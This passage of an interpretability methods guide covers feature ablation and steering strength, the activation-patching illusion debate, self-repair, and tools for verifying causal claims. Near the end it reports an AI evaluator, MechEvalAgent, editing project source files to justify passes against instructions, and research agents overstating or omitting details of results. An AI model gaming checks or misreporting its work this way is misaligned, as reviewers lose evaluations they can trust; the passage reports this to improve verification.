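| Reconstruction, feature ablated | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

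Ablating the feature lowers the preference by 0.8. An experimenter who ablates it in the reconstruction and compares the result with the original run measures a drop of 1.9. The other 1.1 is reconstruction damage. The two parts add up here because the preference is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, so the damage can also change how strongly the model responds to the feature, and subtracting the damage gives only an estimate of the feature's effect.

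Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured the ratio of the discarded error's length to the original vector's length. It was 0.38 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 1.64 for SAEs on GPT-2 small. An all-zero reconstruction would give 1. Text generated from unedited reconstructions was still generally about as coherent as normal text. The damage therefore depends on how behaviour is measured, so it is worth recording a run with the unedited reconstruction for each measure.

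When an experiment edits several layers, the record should state whether the SAE codes at later layers came from the clean run or the already edited run. According to *ReSAE* (2026), writing an SAE's reconstruction back at one layer can cause the inputs to later SAEs to drift from those they were trained on.

The same problem arises with transcoders. Mazur and colleagues use the transcoder to compute the edited MLP's output and the unmodified model as their baseline, so the differences they measure can include the transcoder's approximation error. In one control, they suppressed two unimportant features in one layer at the same strength as in the main experiment. All 85 images stayed unchanged, which suggests that the error had little visible effect, at least in that layer.

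### Strength and its unit

Papers often call the strength α, but its definition varies between papers. The table shows what α = 3 does to the praise feature, whose activation is 2. The last column gives the length of the edit divided by 2.77, the length of h.

| Meaning of α | New activation | Relative size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to α | 3 | 0.36 |
| Add α standard deviations (of 0.5 each) | 3.5 | 0.54 |
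| Add α | 5 | 1.08 |
| Multiply by α | 6 | 1.45 |

The value of α that has no effect also depends on whether α is added or multiplied. It is 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication, where α = 0 fully ablates the feature.

A record can state the unit of an edit and still leave unclear whether the activation was allowed to fall below zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) adds α times a feature-specific scale factor to the activation, but sets any negative result to zero. With an activation of 2 and a scale factor of 1, α = −2 and α = −10 both give zero, so a flat stretch in the results over that range comes from the floor rather than the model. Mazur and colleagues multiply the activation without such a floor. Their setting of −60 turns an activation of 2 into −120, a value the feature could never take by itself.

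A feature's standard deviation depends on the prompts used to calculate it. Suppose a feature reaches 6 on one prompt in a thousand and is inactive on the rest. Its standard deviation over all the prompts is about 0.19, so adding four standard deviations raises the activation only from 6 to 6.76. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculate standard deviations across the prompts of a setting, and many of their features are about this rare, so their upward edits were probably small compared with the activations.

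The size of an edit also depends on the scale of the dictionary's directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend recording how the decoder was normalised. If someone rescales a direction from length 2 to length 1, every activation of that feature has to double to keep the reconstruction the same, and adding 3 to the activation makes half as large an edit as before.

Relative size, shown in the last column of the table, is easier to compare across methods than the raw setting α. Bhalla and colleagues adopted it because their values of α differed so much. On Gemma 2 2B, they used α between 1 and 5 for SAEs and between 100 and 230 for the logit lens, which treats each vocabulary token as a feature.

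But two edits of equal length can still affect the output very differently. Zhang and colleagues tested this with patches for "is" and "are" in Llama 3.1 8B. One dictionary can represent the same activation with more than one sparse code, so they built one patch from the codes of the SAE's encoder and another from codes that they refitted by least squares. They then rescaled the second patch to match the first in different ways:

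- Matching the total length of the two patches left an average difference of 0.181 between their effects on the logits.
- Matching their KL divergence, which measures how far an edit moves the model's whole next-token distribution, left a difference of 0.021.

The encoder's patch made the model prefer the other sentence's answer on 175 of 304 inputs. The refitted patch reproduced all but 11 of those reversals when matched by length, and all of them when matched by KL divergence. Some of this agreement comes from the KL matching itself, because the calculation uses the model's output on the input being tested, including the two answer tokens. When the calculation excluded those tokens, the refitted patch reproduced all but two of the reversals.

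On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the length separately at each token position, rather than matching KL, gave the smallest difference. A record that claims "equal strength" must therefore state which quantity was held equal. It should also include the inputs for which no match was found, since Zhang and colleagues found larger differences among them.

### Strength sweeps

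A sweep repeats the edit at several strengths. Here is an invented one for the published *interp-lab* row, with the feature's activation multiplied by a different factor each time:

| Factor | Score | Change on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| −5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Between 1 and 0 the score falls steadily and little else changes, as expected if the feature promotes the behaviour. At −5 the score has gone back up and unrelated prompts change more than the target does, so the edit has probably broken the model. A record with only the −5 row would make the feature look useless for controlling this behaviour. If the score had instead stayed at 0.92 down to a factor of −1 and then collapsed, that would suggest general damage from a large edit.

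An intervention may work only within a narrow range of strengths. Mazur and colleagues tried to move a red object from the left of an image to the right by amplifying a "right" feature and suppressing a "left" one. At a strength of 3, the composition stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At 10, the object moved in 85%. At 30, 59 of 80 images were degraded beyond recognition, and at 100, 74 of 80 were. Their other experiments each used only one or two strengths.

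Effects can also change irregularly across a sweep. In the multiple-choice experiment, raising the strength from one to four standard deviations increased the average size of the margin change from 0.164 to 0.268, but the change grew at every step for only 51.8% of feature-prompt pairs. A smooth average curve can hide this, as can a record that keeps only the best setting. One of *interp-lab*'s commands tests several steering strengths, then writes rows for the most specific one, meaning the one with the best balance between target effect and side effects. Keeping the whole sweep is safer, since the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it would on new prompts.

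### Measuring behaviour

The simplest measures come from the model's scores for the next token, called logits. The difference between two answers' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it does not flatten out near 0 or 1 as a probability does. But it leaves out every other token the model might write. If an edit lowers the logits of "is" and "are" by 5 each, their difference stays the same, although the model may now write neither. Storing both probabilities with the difference shows this.

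Neither measure alone shows whether the answer changed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues recorded 41,280 edits of their selected features on questions and options. The features had a measurable influence on the margin, but only 35 edits turned a wrong answer into a right one, and only 36 did the reverse.

Longer outputs need a judge, and the field had no standard measures for this in November 2024, when Bhalla and colleagues proposed two. They steered four language models toward ten topics, such as coffee and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts. The first measure, intervention success rate, was the share of outputs that contained the topic word. The second, coherence, was a Llama model's rating of whether the text was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Human raters who did not know the condition scored 100 outputs per model, and the correlations between their ratings and the Llama model's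 ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

A record must include both the word test and the coherence score because strong edits can score well on the word test by ruining the text. One output about travelling alone repeated "coffee shops" until it reached the token limit. It passed the word test, but the judge gave it a coherence score of 2. Perplexity, a common automatic measure of how predictable a text is, did not detect such failures because repetition is very predictable.

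Bhalla and colleagues measured the trade-off between steering success and coherence. The logit lens reached a success rate of about 0.5 with coherence close to that of unedited text, and a refined version, the tuned lens, reached about 0.6. The SAEs did worse, and asking the model to write about the topic beat every method. The models tested were small and from 2024 or earlier, but the same trade-off applies to any steering experiment.

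A person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge the images. Mazur and colleagues collected labels for 4,099 items in ten experiments. For each item, an annotator saw the prompt, the original image and the edited image, and answered a fixed question by choosing from a closed list of labels. The items were shuffled, and annotators did not know which edit had produced each image. This blinding keeps annotators' expectations about an edit from influencing their labels.

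Three annotators labelled 1,524 of the items, and their agreement was good. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.80 for each pair. Each of the other 2,575 items had only one annotator.

The team then had a vision-language model label everything again. The direction of every comparison stayed the same, but some numbers changed a lot. In one experiment, they suppressed features for words related to baseball, such as "glove", to see whether a baseball bat would turn into a plain stick. Human annotators saw that outcome in 87.5% of images and the model saw it in 37.5%, largely because it still counted many of the sticks as bats. Because the measured success rate depends on who or what rates the images and on the exact wording of the question, a record must include both along with the rate.

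## What an intervention effect does and does not show

A good intervention record shows that an edit changed a measure of behaviour. Papers often conclude more than this, namely that the model itself uses the feature to produce the behaviour. Written out, the argument is:

1. Changing feature F changed behaviour B.
2. The edit changed only F.
3. The edited state resembles states that the model normally enters.
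4. Therefore the model uses F to produce B.

Researchers seldom state steps 2 and 3. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three assumptions behind patching: the patched components account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and the measure reflects the behaviour of interest.

Step 1 is the most secure because the controls in the previous section can establish it for the prompts tested, but it still depends on the measure. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components look most important, which is another reason to record both.

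### Whether the edit changed only F

An edit that keeps the SAE's error avoids reconstruction damage, but it can still affect more than one feature because feature directions overlap. In the first section's toy dictionary, the praise feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so adding 4 times this direction changes the vector by (2.4, 3.2). A later component that reads another feature's direction, (1, 0), then receives 2.4 more than before, even though the edit was meant to change only the praise feature.

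The best reply is that this overlap is also present when nobody intervenes. Whenever the praise feature fires, it adds to its neighbours' directions in the same proportion, and the later layers learned to work with that during training. This is a good defence of edits of ordinary size, but a weaker one of steering at several times the natural activation, and it does not help if the direction itself mixes concepts. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues) gives such mixing as one reason why a steering vector that changes politeness may not be the variable the model itself uses for politeness.

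### States the model never enters

Setting a direction to its mean value or to zero can put the model in a state it never normally enters. For example, suppose a direction has the value +1 when the first name in a sentence is the right answer and −1 when the second name is. If the two cases are equally common, the mean is 0, a value that no sentence produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats mean ablation and zero ablation as doses of different sizes, some of which fall outside the natural range.

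Copying a value from a real text ensures that the value can occur, but the combination may still be impossible because the rest of the vector comes from another text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that various common interventions shift activations away from their natural distribution. The paper calls this shift harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that change the result.

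Nobody has a general method for telling whether an intervention succeeded for the right reason. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the main obstacle is that researchers do not know which interventions in a real network did, which leaves them nothing to check a detector against. Measuring how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states is not enough, because harmless changes also increase that distance.

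An experiment can still be valid even if it puts the model in a state outside the natural distribution. If praise and film vocabulary always occurred together, only such a state could show which of them the model responds to. Leaving the distribution is a problem only if doing so produced the effect.

### The patching illusion

The first section gave a three-number example of a patch that succeeds through a route the model does not normally use. The argument comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). A two-number version of the example shows why ordinary checks miss the problem.

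Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is 0 on every review, but it drives the output: any value there would pass straight through to the answer. Now patch a negative review, the base (−1, 0), from a positive one, the source (1, 0), along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

- The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2.
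- The patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base.
- The result is (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1.

The reviews differed in the first coordinate, and the patch wrote part of that difference into the second coordinate, which had been 0 for both. The forum post *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* calls this a "bridge" between the two directions. Patching along either coordinate alone leaves the output at 0, and so does replacing the whole base vector with the source vector.

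This patch passes several reasonable checks. The direction v separates positive from negative reviews, and the value written along it came from a real review. The patched vector has length 1, like both originals. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that such an edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two states. Here the edit has length 1.41 and the difference has length 2, so a limit on the size of edits would not catch this patch.

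Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping, then "John gave a bottle of milk to", and has to continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads, called name movers, use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

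Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the answer as intended. They searched both the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which contributes little to the task as a whole. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. A direction in those dimensions could still track the names.

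| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

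A fall of 100% would leave no preference between the names on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a component that cannot reach the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer instead of weakening it, which counts against the MLP direction. In the residual stream, all three patches work. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction there also has a larger effect than the whole-state patch, so a larger effect does not by itself show that a direction is an illusion.

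Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The patch needs one direction that correlates with the concept and another that could change the output, and a layer with thousands of neurons will usually have both. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This is their most persuasive control, because training cannot have put a representation of name position into random weights.

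### The replies

The main published objection is *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the test of removing the ignored part can reject a correct direction. Its example is a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃ = x. The third value carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the output weights cancel most of this direction. Removing the cancelled part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives an output of 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

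The example's result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as it is in Makelov and colleagues' code. Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along it gives the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. However, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so it also passes the test. The test cannot separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that it cannot define a false explanation. This argument does not affect the separate evidence from the whole-MLP patch and the random weights.

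They also object to the word "illusion", because a faithful representation will generally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores. They call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". That is true, but it does not show that the model normally uses the MLP direction.

They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find any structure. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. For example, if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% although nothing important has changed. GPT-2's average logit difference was much larger than in that example, however. It was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one component that moves the answer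 halfway matters.

The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect such directions to fail on any other fact. The name experiment used new names and sentence templates for testing, so this objection does not apply there.

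Makelov and colleagues themselves raise a further objection, that the MLP may represent the concept twice, with opposite effects. The two-number example can be read this way if the activation is described by its components along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. On a positive review, the first component contributes +0.5 to the output and the second −0.5, and on a negative review the signs are reversed. Both directions track the concept and affect the output, but their effects cancel until a patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out for a given layer, but they consider it unlikely because it would require nearly exact cancellation in layer after layer, and because random weights give the same result.

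The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got almost the same figures, changing 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Geiger, who had helped develop the search method, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The dispute does not change the practical lesson for step 4 of the argument, which is that a direction found by optimisation needs further evidence even when it is effective. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position must pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

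### When a used component looks unnecessary

The opposite mistake is to ablate a component, see no change and conclude that the model does not use it. Bayat Makou and colleagues got a result that could lead to this mistake when they reran the name task in Murano. They replaced the output of each attention head in turn, at the last token, with its output on a corrupted prompt. Replacing the three heads that Wang and colleagues had called name movers lowered the logit difference most. As that term suggests, these heads directed 81%, 74% and 46% of their attention from the last token to the right name. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced all three outputs with averages, the model preferred the right answer slightly more, with the logit difference rising from 3.484 to 3.520.

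The two experiments held different things fixed. In the patching sweep, Murano froze every other attention head at its original output, so no other head could respond to the change. In the ablation step, it replaced only the chosen outputs, so later heads could compute new ones. The replacements also differed. A corrupted prompt can supply a signal for the wrong name, whereas an average over many prompts may favour neither name.

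Other parts of a network often compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer of Chinchilla 7B caused another layer to increase its effect. This happened even though Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a suspected cause of self-repair because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach it to develop redundant components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates the size of the repair by subtraction. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3.

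In the name task, earlier work had found backup name movers, heads that take over when an experimenter ablates the main ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a rival account in which other heads act as counterweights. They oppose the name movers even in the intact model, and their opposition disappears along with its target. Of the heads it could test, the seven that followed its predicted relation between dose and effect were all counterweights. With invented numbers, both accounts produce the same null result:

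| Contribution to the logit difference | Name movers | Heads that respond | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups, intact model | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Backups, name movers ablated | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Counterweights, intact model | 3.0 | −3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Counterweights, name movers ablated | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Under both accounts, the name movers contribute 3.0 in the intact model. The accounts differ on what the responding heads do before the ablation, which an experimenter can measure in an unedited run. Repeating the ablation with all other heads frozen would show how much of the missing effect comes from the other heads' response.

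Bayat Makou and colleagues ran neither test, and they rightly claim only that their result does not show the three heads to be necessary. With this replacement and these prompts, the model could do the task without the heads' usual output. This does not show that the heads do nothing in ordinary use, or that backups explain the result.

Testing components one at a time can also miss a signal that several of them share. Wu and colleagues changed 0% of answers when they searched for the name-position signal in each layer-8 head separately, but about 48% when they searched that layer's whole attention output.

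### Which claims each experiment supports

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity. To test sufficiency, researchers patch the component's activation into a run on a prompt that lacks the relevant information and see whether the behaviour appears. This test is weaker than the definition requires, because the rest of the model is still running.

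Removing a head and patching it into another run can give different answers about whether the head matters. Suppose heads A and B are both active, and either is enough to produce an answer. Removing A changes nothing, but patching A into a run where neither head is active produces the answer. If the answer instead requires both heads, removing A eliminates it, but patching in A alone does not produce it. Using only one of the tests would miss A in one of these two cases.

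Joshi and colleagues organise such claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest level concerns what occurs together, the next what happens on average after an intervention, and the highest what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests:

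- If an activation predicts refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- If changing the activation changes the refusal rate, they have an effect under the tested conditions. They have not shown that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that it will work against new attempts to get around refusals.
- If a particular prompt got past the model's refusal, they can ask which change would have made the model refuse it. The answer concerns that one run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions about how the model works.

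Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the highest level. Neural networks make this level easier to reach than most subjects do, since an experimenter can run exactly the same prompt again with the component removed. A patient cannot take the same illness twice. But the experimenter still has to specify what else stays fixed, and the name-mover result suggests how much may depend on that choice. Applied to the experiments in this section, the hierarchy gives roughly the following:

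| Experiment | What a positive result supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a component in | It is enough to shift the answer on the tested prompts | It is necessary, or the only route |
| Patch along a learned direction | The direction can control the answer | The model normally carries the signal there |
| Ablate, with other parts free to respond | The model needs the component, given what remains | The component does the whole job |
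| Ablate, with other parts frozen | The component contributes directly | The intact model would fail without it |
| Steer | The direction is a usable control | The model uses it as a variable for the concept |

A negative result is harder to use in every row, since redundancy or a badly chosen strength or layer can produce one.

To support a claim about a mechanism, researchers have to test the proposed route as well as its end points. In Murano's rerun, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the route that carries information about which name to avoid to the name movers. They changed only what the earlier heads send to the name movers' queries. This lowered the logit difference for two of the three heads, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts, and raised it by 4.9% for the third. The result therefore supports the route for two heads, which is more specific than saying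 "the circuit replicates".

Even a well-tested explanation of how an intervention produces its effect may be one of several that fit the evidence. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network, and a third that found both partly correct and traced the conflict to their methods.

Papers are often worded more strongly than their experiments justify. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They counted possible readings, and a verb such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field rather than a causal claim, so the result does not mean that half the findings are wrong.

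Some researchers consider natural use less important than practical success. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by performance on well-chosen tasks, whatever the underlying mechanism. This standard is reasonable for someone who needs a control that works on a known set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues answer that users can't predict when a control chosen this way will stop working, and that edits to a model's knowledge have failed when someone rephrased the question.

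## Turning records into claims that others can check

Most claims about a feature rest on hundreds of intervention rows, which a researcher can combine in different ways. With 500 rows for the praise feature, the researcher could report the average effect, the effect on the clearest reviews, or whichever measure changed most. Other people can check the claim only if it comes with a test that specifies the prompts, the measure, the control, how large the effect must be, and what result would count against the claim. The researcher should fix this test before seeing the results, because almost any set of rows will pass some test chosen afterward.

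### Four files for one claim

AutoMechInterp, an open-source project, packs a claim, its test and its data into a bundle of four files, and a program then applies the test. The project does not search for mechanisms. Its rule, in AutoMechInterp's *The Benchmark Contract*, is that any tool may propose a claim but only the evaluator program decides whether to accept it. According to AutoMechInterp's *File Formats And Schemas*, the files hold the following:

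- `protocol.yaml` is the test. It gives the model and task, the grid of conditions to run, the controls, the thresholds, the statistical rules and the budget.
- `hypothesis.jsonl` has one row per claim, with a stable ID, the type and location of the component, the direction of the intervention and the claim in words.
- `evaluation_result.json` contains the raw results for each cell of the grid, including the controls.
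- `manifest.json` lists a SHA-256 hash for the required files. A hash is a 64-character fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes.

The evaluator runs a fixed set of checks, called gates, that cover causal evidence, negative controls, robustness, sensitivity to the method, statistics and file integrity. Each gate returns `pass`, `fail` or `not_evaluated`, and the program derives an overall grade from these outcomes.

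### One feature claim in a bundle

Here is an invented case. A researcher explores 200 film reviews and comes to suspect feature 312 of an SAE. The claim is: "Ablating feature 312 lowers the model's preference for 'positive' over 'negative' on film reviews." The protocol requires 200 new reviews, three ways of wording the question, two kinds of ablation, and a control feature that fires about as often. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells, but the run on wording C stops early and two cells stay empty. The table shows how far each edit lowered the logit difference:

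| Wording | Feature set to zero | Feature set to its mean | Control set to zero | Control set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | missing | 0.1 | missing |

The researcher had written these thresholds into the protocol:

| Gate | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal evidence | Setting the feature to zero lowers the measure by at least 0.5 on average | 0.8 | Pass |
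| Control | The control's average effect is at most a quarter of the feature's | 0.13, about a sixth | Pass |
| Robustness | At least 0.5 for every wording | 0.1 for C | Fail |
| Method sensitivity | The two ablations differ by at most 30% for every wording | No second ablation for C | Not evaluated |

A paper that reported only the average of 0.8 would have hidden the problem with wording C.

The last two gates call for different responses, but a yes-or-no summary would treat them alike. The missing cells are no evidence either way, and the researcher can fill them by finishing the run. The robustness failure is evidence against the claim as worded. Narrowing the claim to wordings A and B may well be right, but the researcher would be choosing the new claim after seeing these results, so it needs a new protocol and new reviews.

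In practice, the two outcomes sometimes overlap. According to AutoMechInterp's *Quickstart (10 min)*, a bundle without the fresh data fails the `confirmatory_present` gate, so a failure can also mean that evidence is missing. AutoMechInterp's *Interpret Results* therefore advises users to sort failures into missing and contradictory evidence, and to look at the final grade last. The invented claim best fits the grade `causal_tested_unstable`, which is for claims with causal evidence that is not yet stable.

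The new reviews matter because the researcher picked one feature out of a large dictionary. If no feature in a dictionary of 16,384 had any effect, testing them all at the usual 5% level would still produce about 819 false positives. The researcher can correct for this by requiring p < 0.000003 for each feature, or can choose one feature using the first set of reviews and test only that feature on the second.

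Researchers who check results as they arrive and stop once the results look good need a further safeguard. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides confidence sequences that stay valid when researchers do this. In tests that included GPT-2's name task, it showed when apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

### What a hash or a rerun proves

People use words like "verified" and "reproduced" for checks of very different strength:

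| Check | What agreement shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches the hash in its bundle | Nobody changed the file after making the manifest | When the author wrote the file |
| The protocol matches a hash published before the experiment | The author did not adjust the test afterwards | Whether the author had already seen results in private |
| The evaluator gives the same verdict again | The verdict follows from the files | Whether the numbers came from a model |
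| The authors' code gives the same numbers again | The code produces the reported result | Whether the code does what the paper describes |
| New code, written from the description, gives the same result | The result does not depend on an undisclosed choice in the code | Whether it holds for other prompts and models |

The hashes in an AutoMechInterp bundle give only the first kind of assurance. In AutoMechInterp's *Tutorial*, authors write the protocol first but compute the hashes last, from the finished files. In the invented case, the researcher could therefore see the result for wording C, lower the robustness threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, regenerate the manifest and submit a bundle in which every hash matches. Publishing the protocol's hash before the run would prevent this.

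AutoMechInterp's review command reruns the evaluation, three times in the documented examples, which repeats the decision but not the model experiment. The project's *Quickstart* fills its practice bundle using a runner in `mock` mode, which is sensible for a tutorial. Invented numbers like these can have correct hashes and receive the same verdict every time, so passing the check doesn't show that the experiment was run.

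### Running the code as well as reading the paper

Independent replication is a much stronger check, but reviewers rarely have time for it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried to automate it with MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents built on the coding tool Claude Code. The system receives a project's plan, code, data and report. One agent repeats the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions, and another compares the results. Other agents check whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the finding extends to a new model, new data or a related task. All the agents answer fixed pass-or-fail questions.

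Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating known work and ten investigating open questions, and people had written the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The first figure probably overstates the problem, because a code block that crashes fails its check, and research agents often fixed such errors in the next block. The team also ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it.

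Some failures were serious, though. One agent studying how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Rerunning that code would have reproduced 0.66 without revealing the problem. Another agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's baseline performance.

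Three of the paper's authors also evaluated the projects by hand, one person per project, using the same questions. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. The same three people rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but nobody outside the team has confirmed the 51 extra failures.

The comparison with weaker versions of the system is more informative. The full system agreed with the human judges on more than 80% of answers, while versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, averaged about 45%, slightly worse than chance.

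An automatic evaluator also needs checking. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues tightened the instructions and restricted file access, which nearly solved the problem. Comparing file hashes from before and after the evaluation would expose any remaining edits.

### Predicting before testing

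A claim gains more support from predicting new results than from fitting old ones. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at ICML 2026, builds a three-stage procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate on this idea:

1. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it on models that played no part in finding the mechanism.
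2. The researcher intervenes on the mechanism, with controls and several strengths.
3. The researcher applies the claim to conditions outside the original range without changing any settings.

Bugaud tried the procedure on Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network, with a claim about internal dimensions that do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 tests. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

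Bugaud rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds registered in advance. The test can therefore come out negative, which makes these near-perfect figures more informative. Applying the first stage to language models is harder. A researcher can train 300 small recurrent networks, but a claim about a feature of Gemma 2 usually concerns one model with one published dictionary. The researcher can hold out prompts instead, which tests whether the claim extends to new text but not whether other models share the mechanism.

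### Five grades of evidence

Passing one test does not place a claim on the way from a plausible label to a full explanation. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework that borrows from the grading of evidence in medicine, sorts claims into five tiers:

| Tier | Minimum evidence, added to that of the tier below | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined concept, a testable prediction and a measurement | SAE features described from their activations |
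| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random one of equal size | Most published circuits |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The component can produce the behaviour largely by itself and affects other behaviours much less | A circuit for comparing years |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new kinds of prompts or another model size | Heads that continue repeated sequences |
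| 5. Validated within scope | Every part has a known function, and a new numerical prediction has come true | Modular addition in a toy transformer |

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 1* illustrates the lowest tier with an SAE feature for nouns in GPT-2. The feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a direction that detects nouns, and 18 of its 20 strongest examples are nouns. The label may be correct, but nobody has changed the feature to see what happens.

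To move a claim up to "causally suggestive", a researcher has to ablate the component it describes, name the type of ablation, and report the effect with a confidence interval alongside the effect of a random control. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* gives sample figures for the name-task circuit. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 0.73, and ablating random heads lowers it by 0.12. The text gives no unit for the 0.73, but it is presumably a share of the baseline, since the sample also puts the absolute effect at 2.1 logits.

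Tier 3 adds two main requirements. The circuit must reproduce the behaviour when the researcher ablates the rest of the model, and ablating the circuit must damage the target behaviour far more than other behaviours, for example by a factor of more than ten. Tier 4 requires more than repeating the same method with other settings, because both runs could share a flaw.

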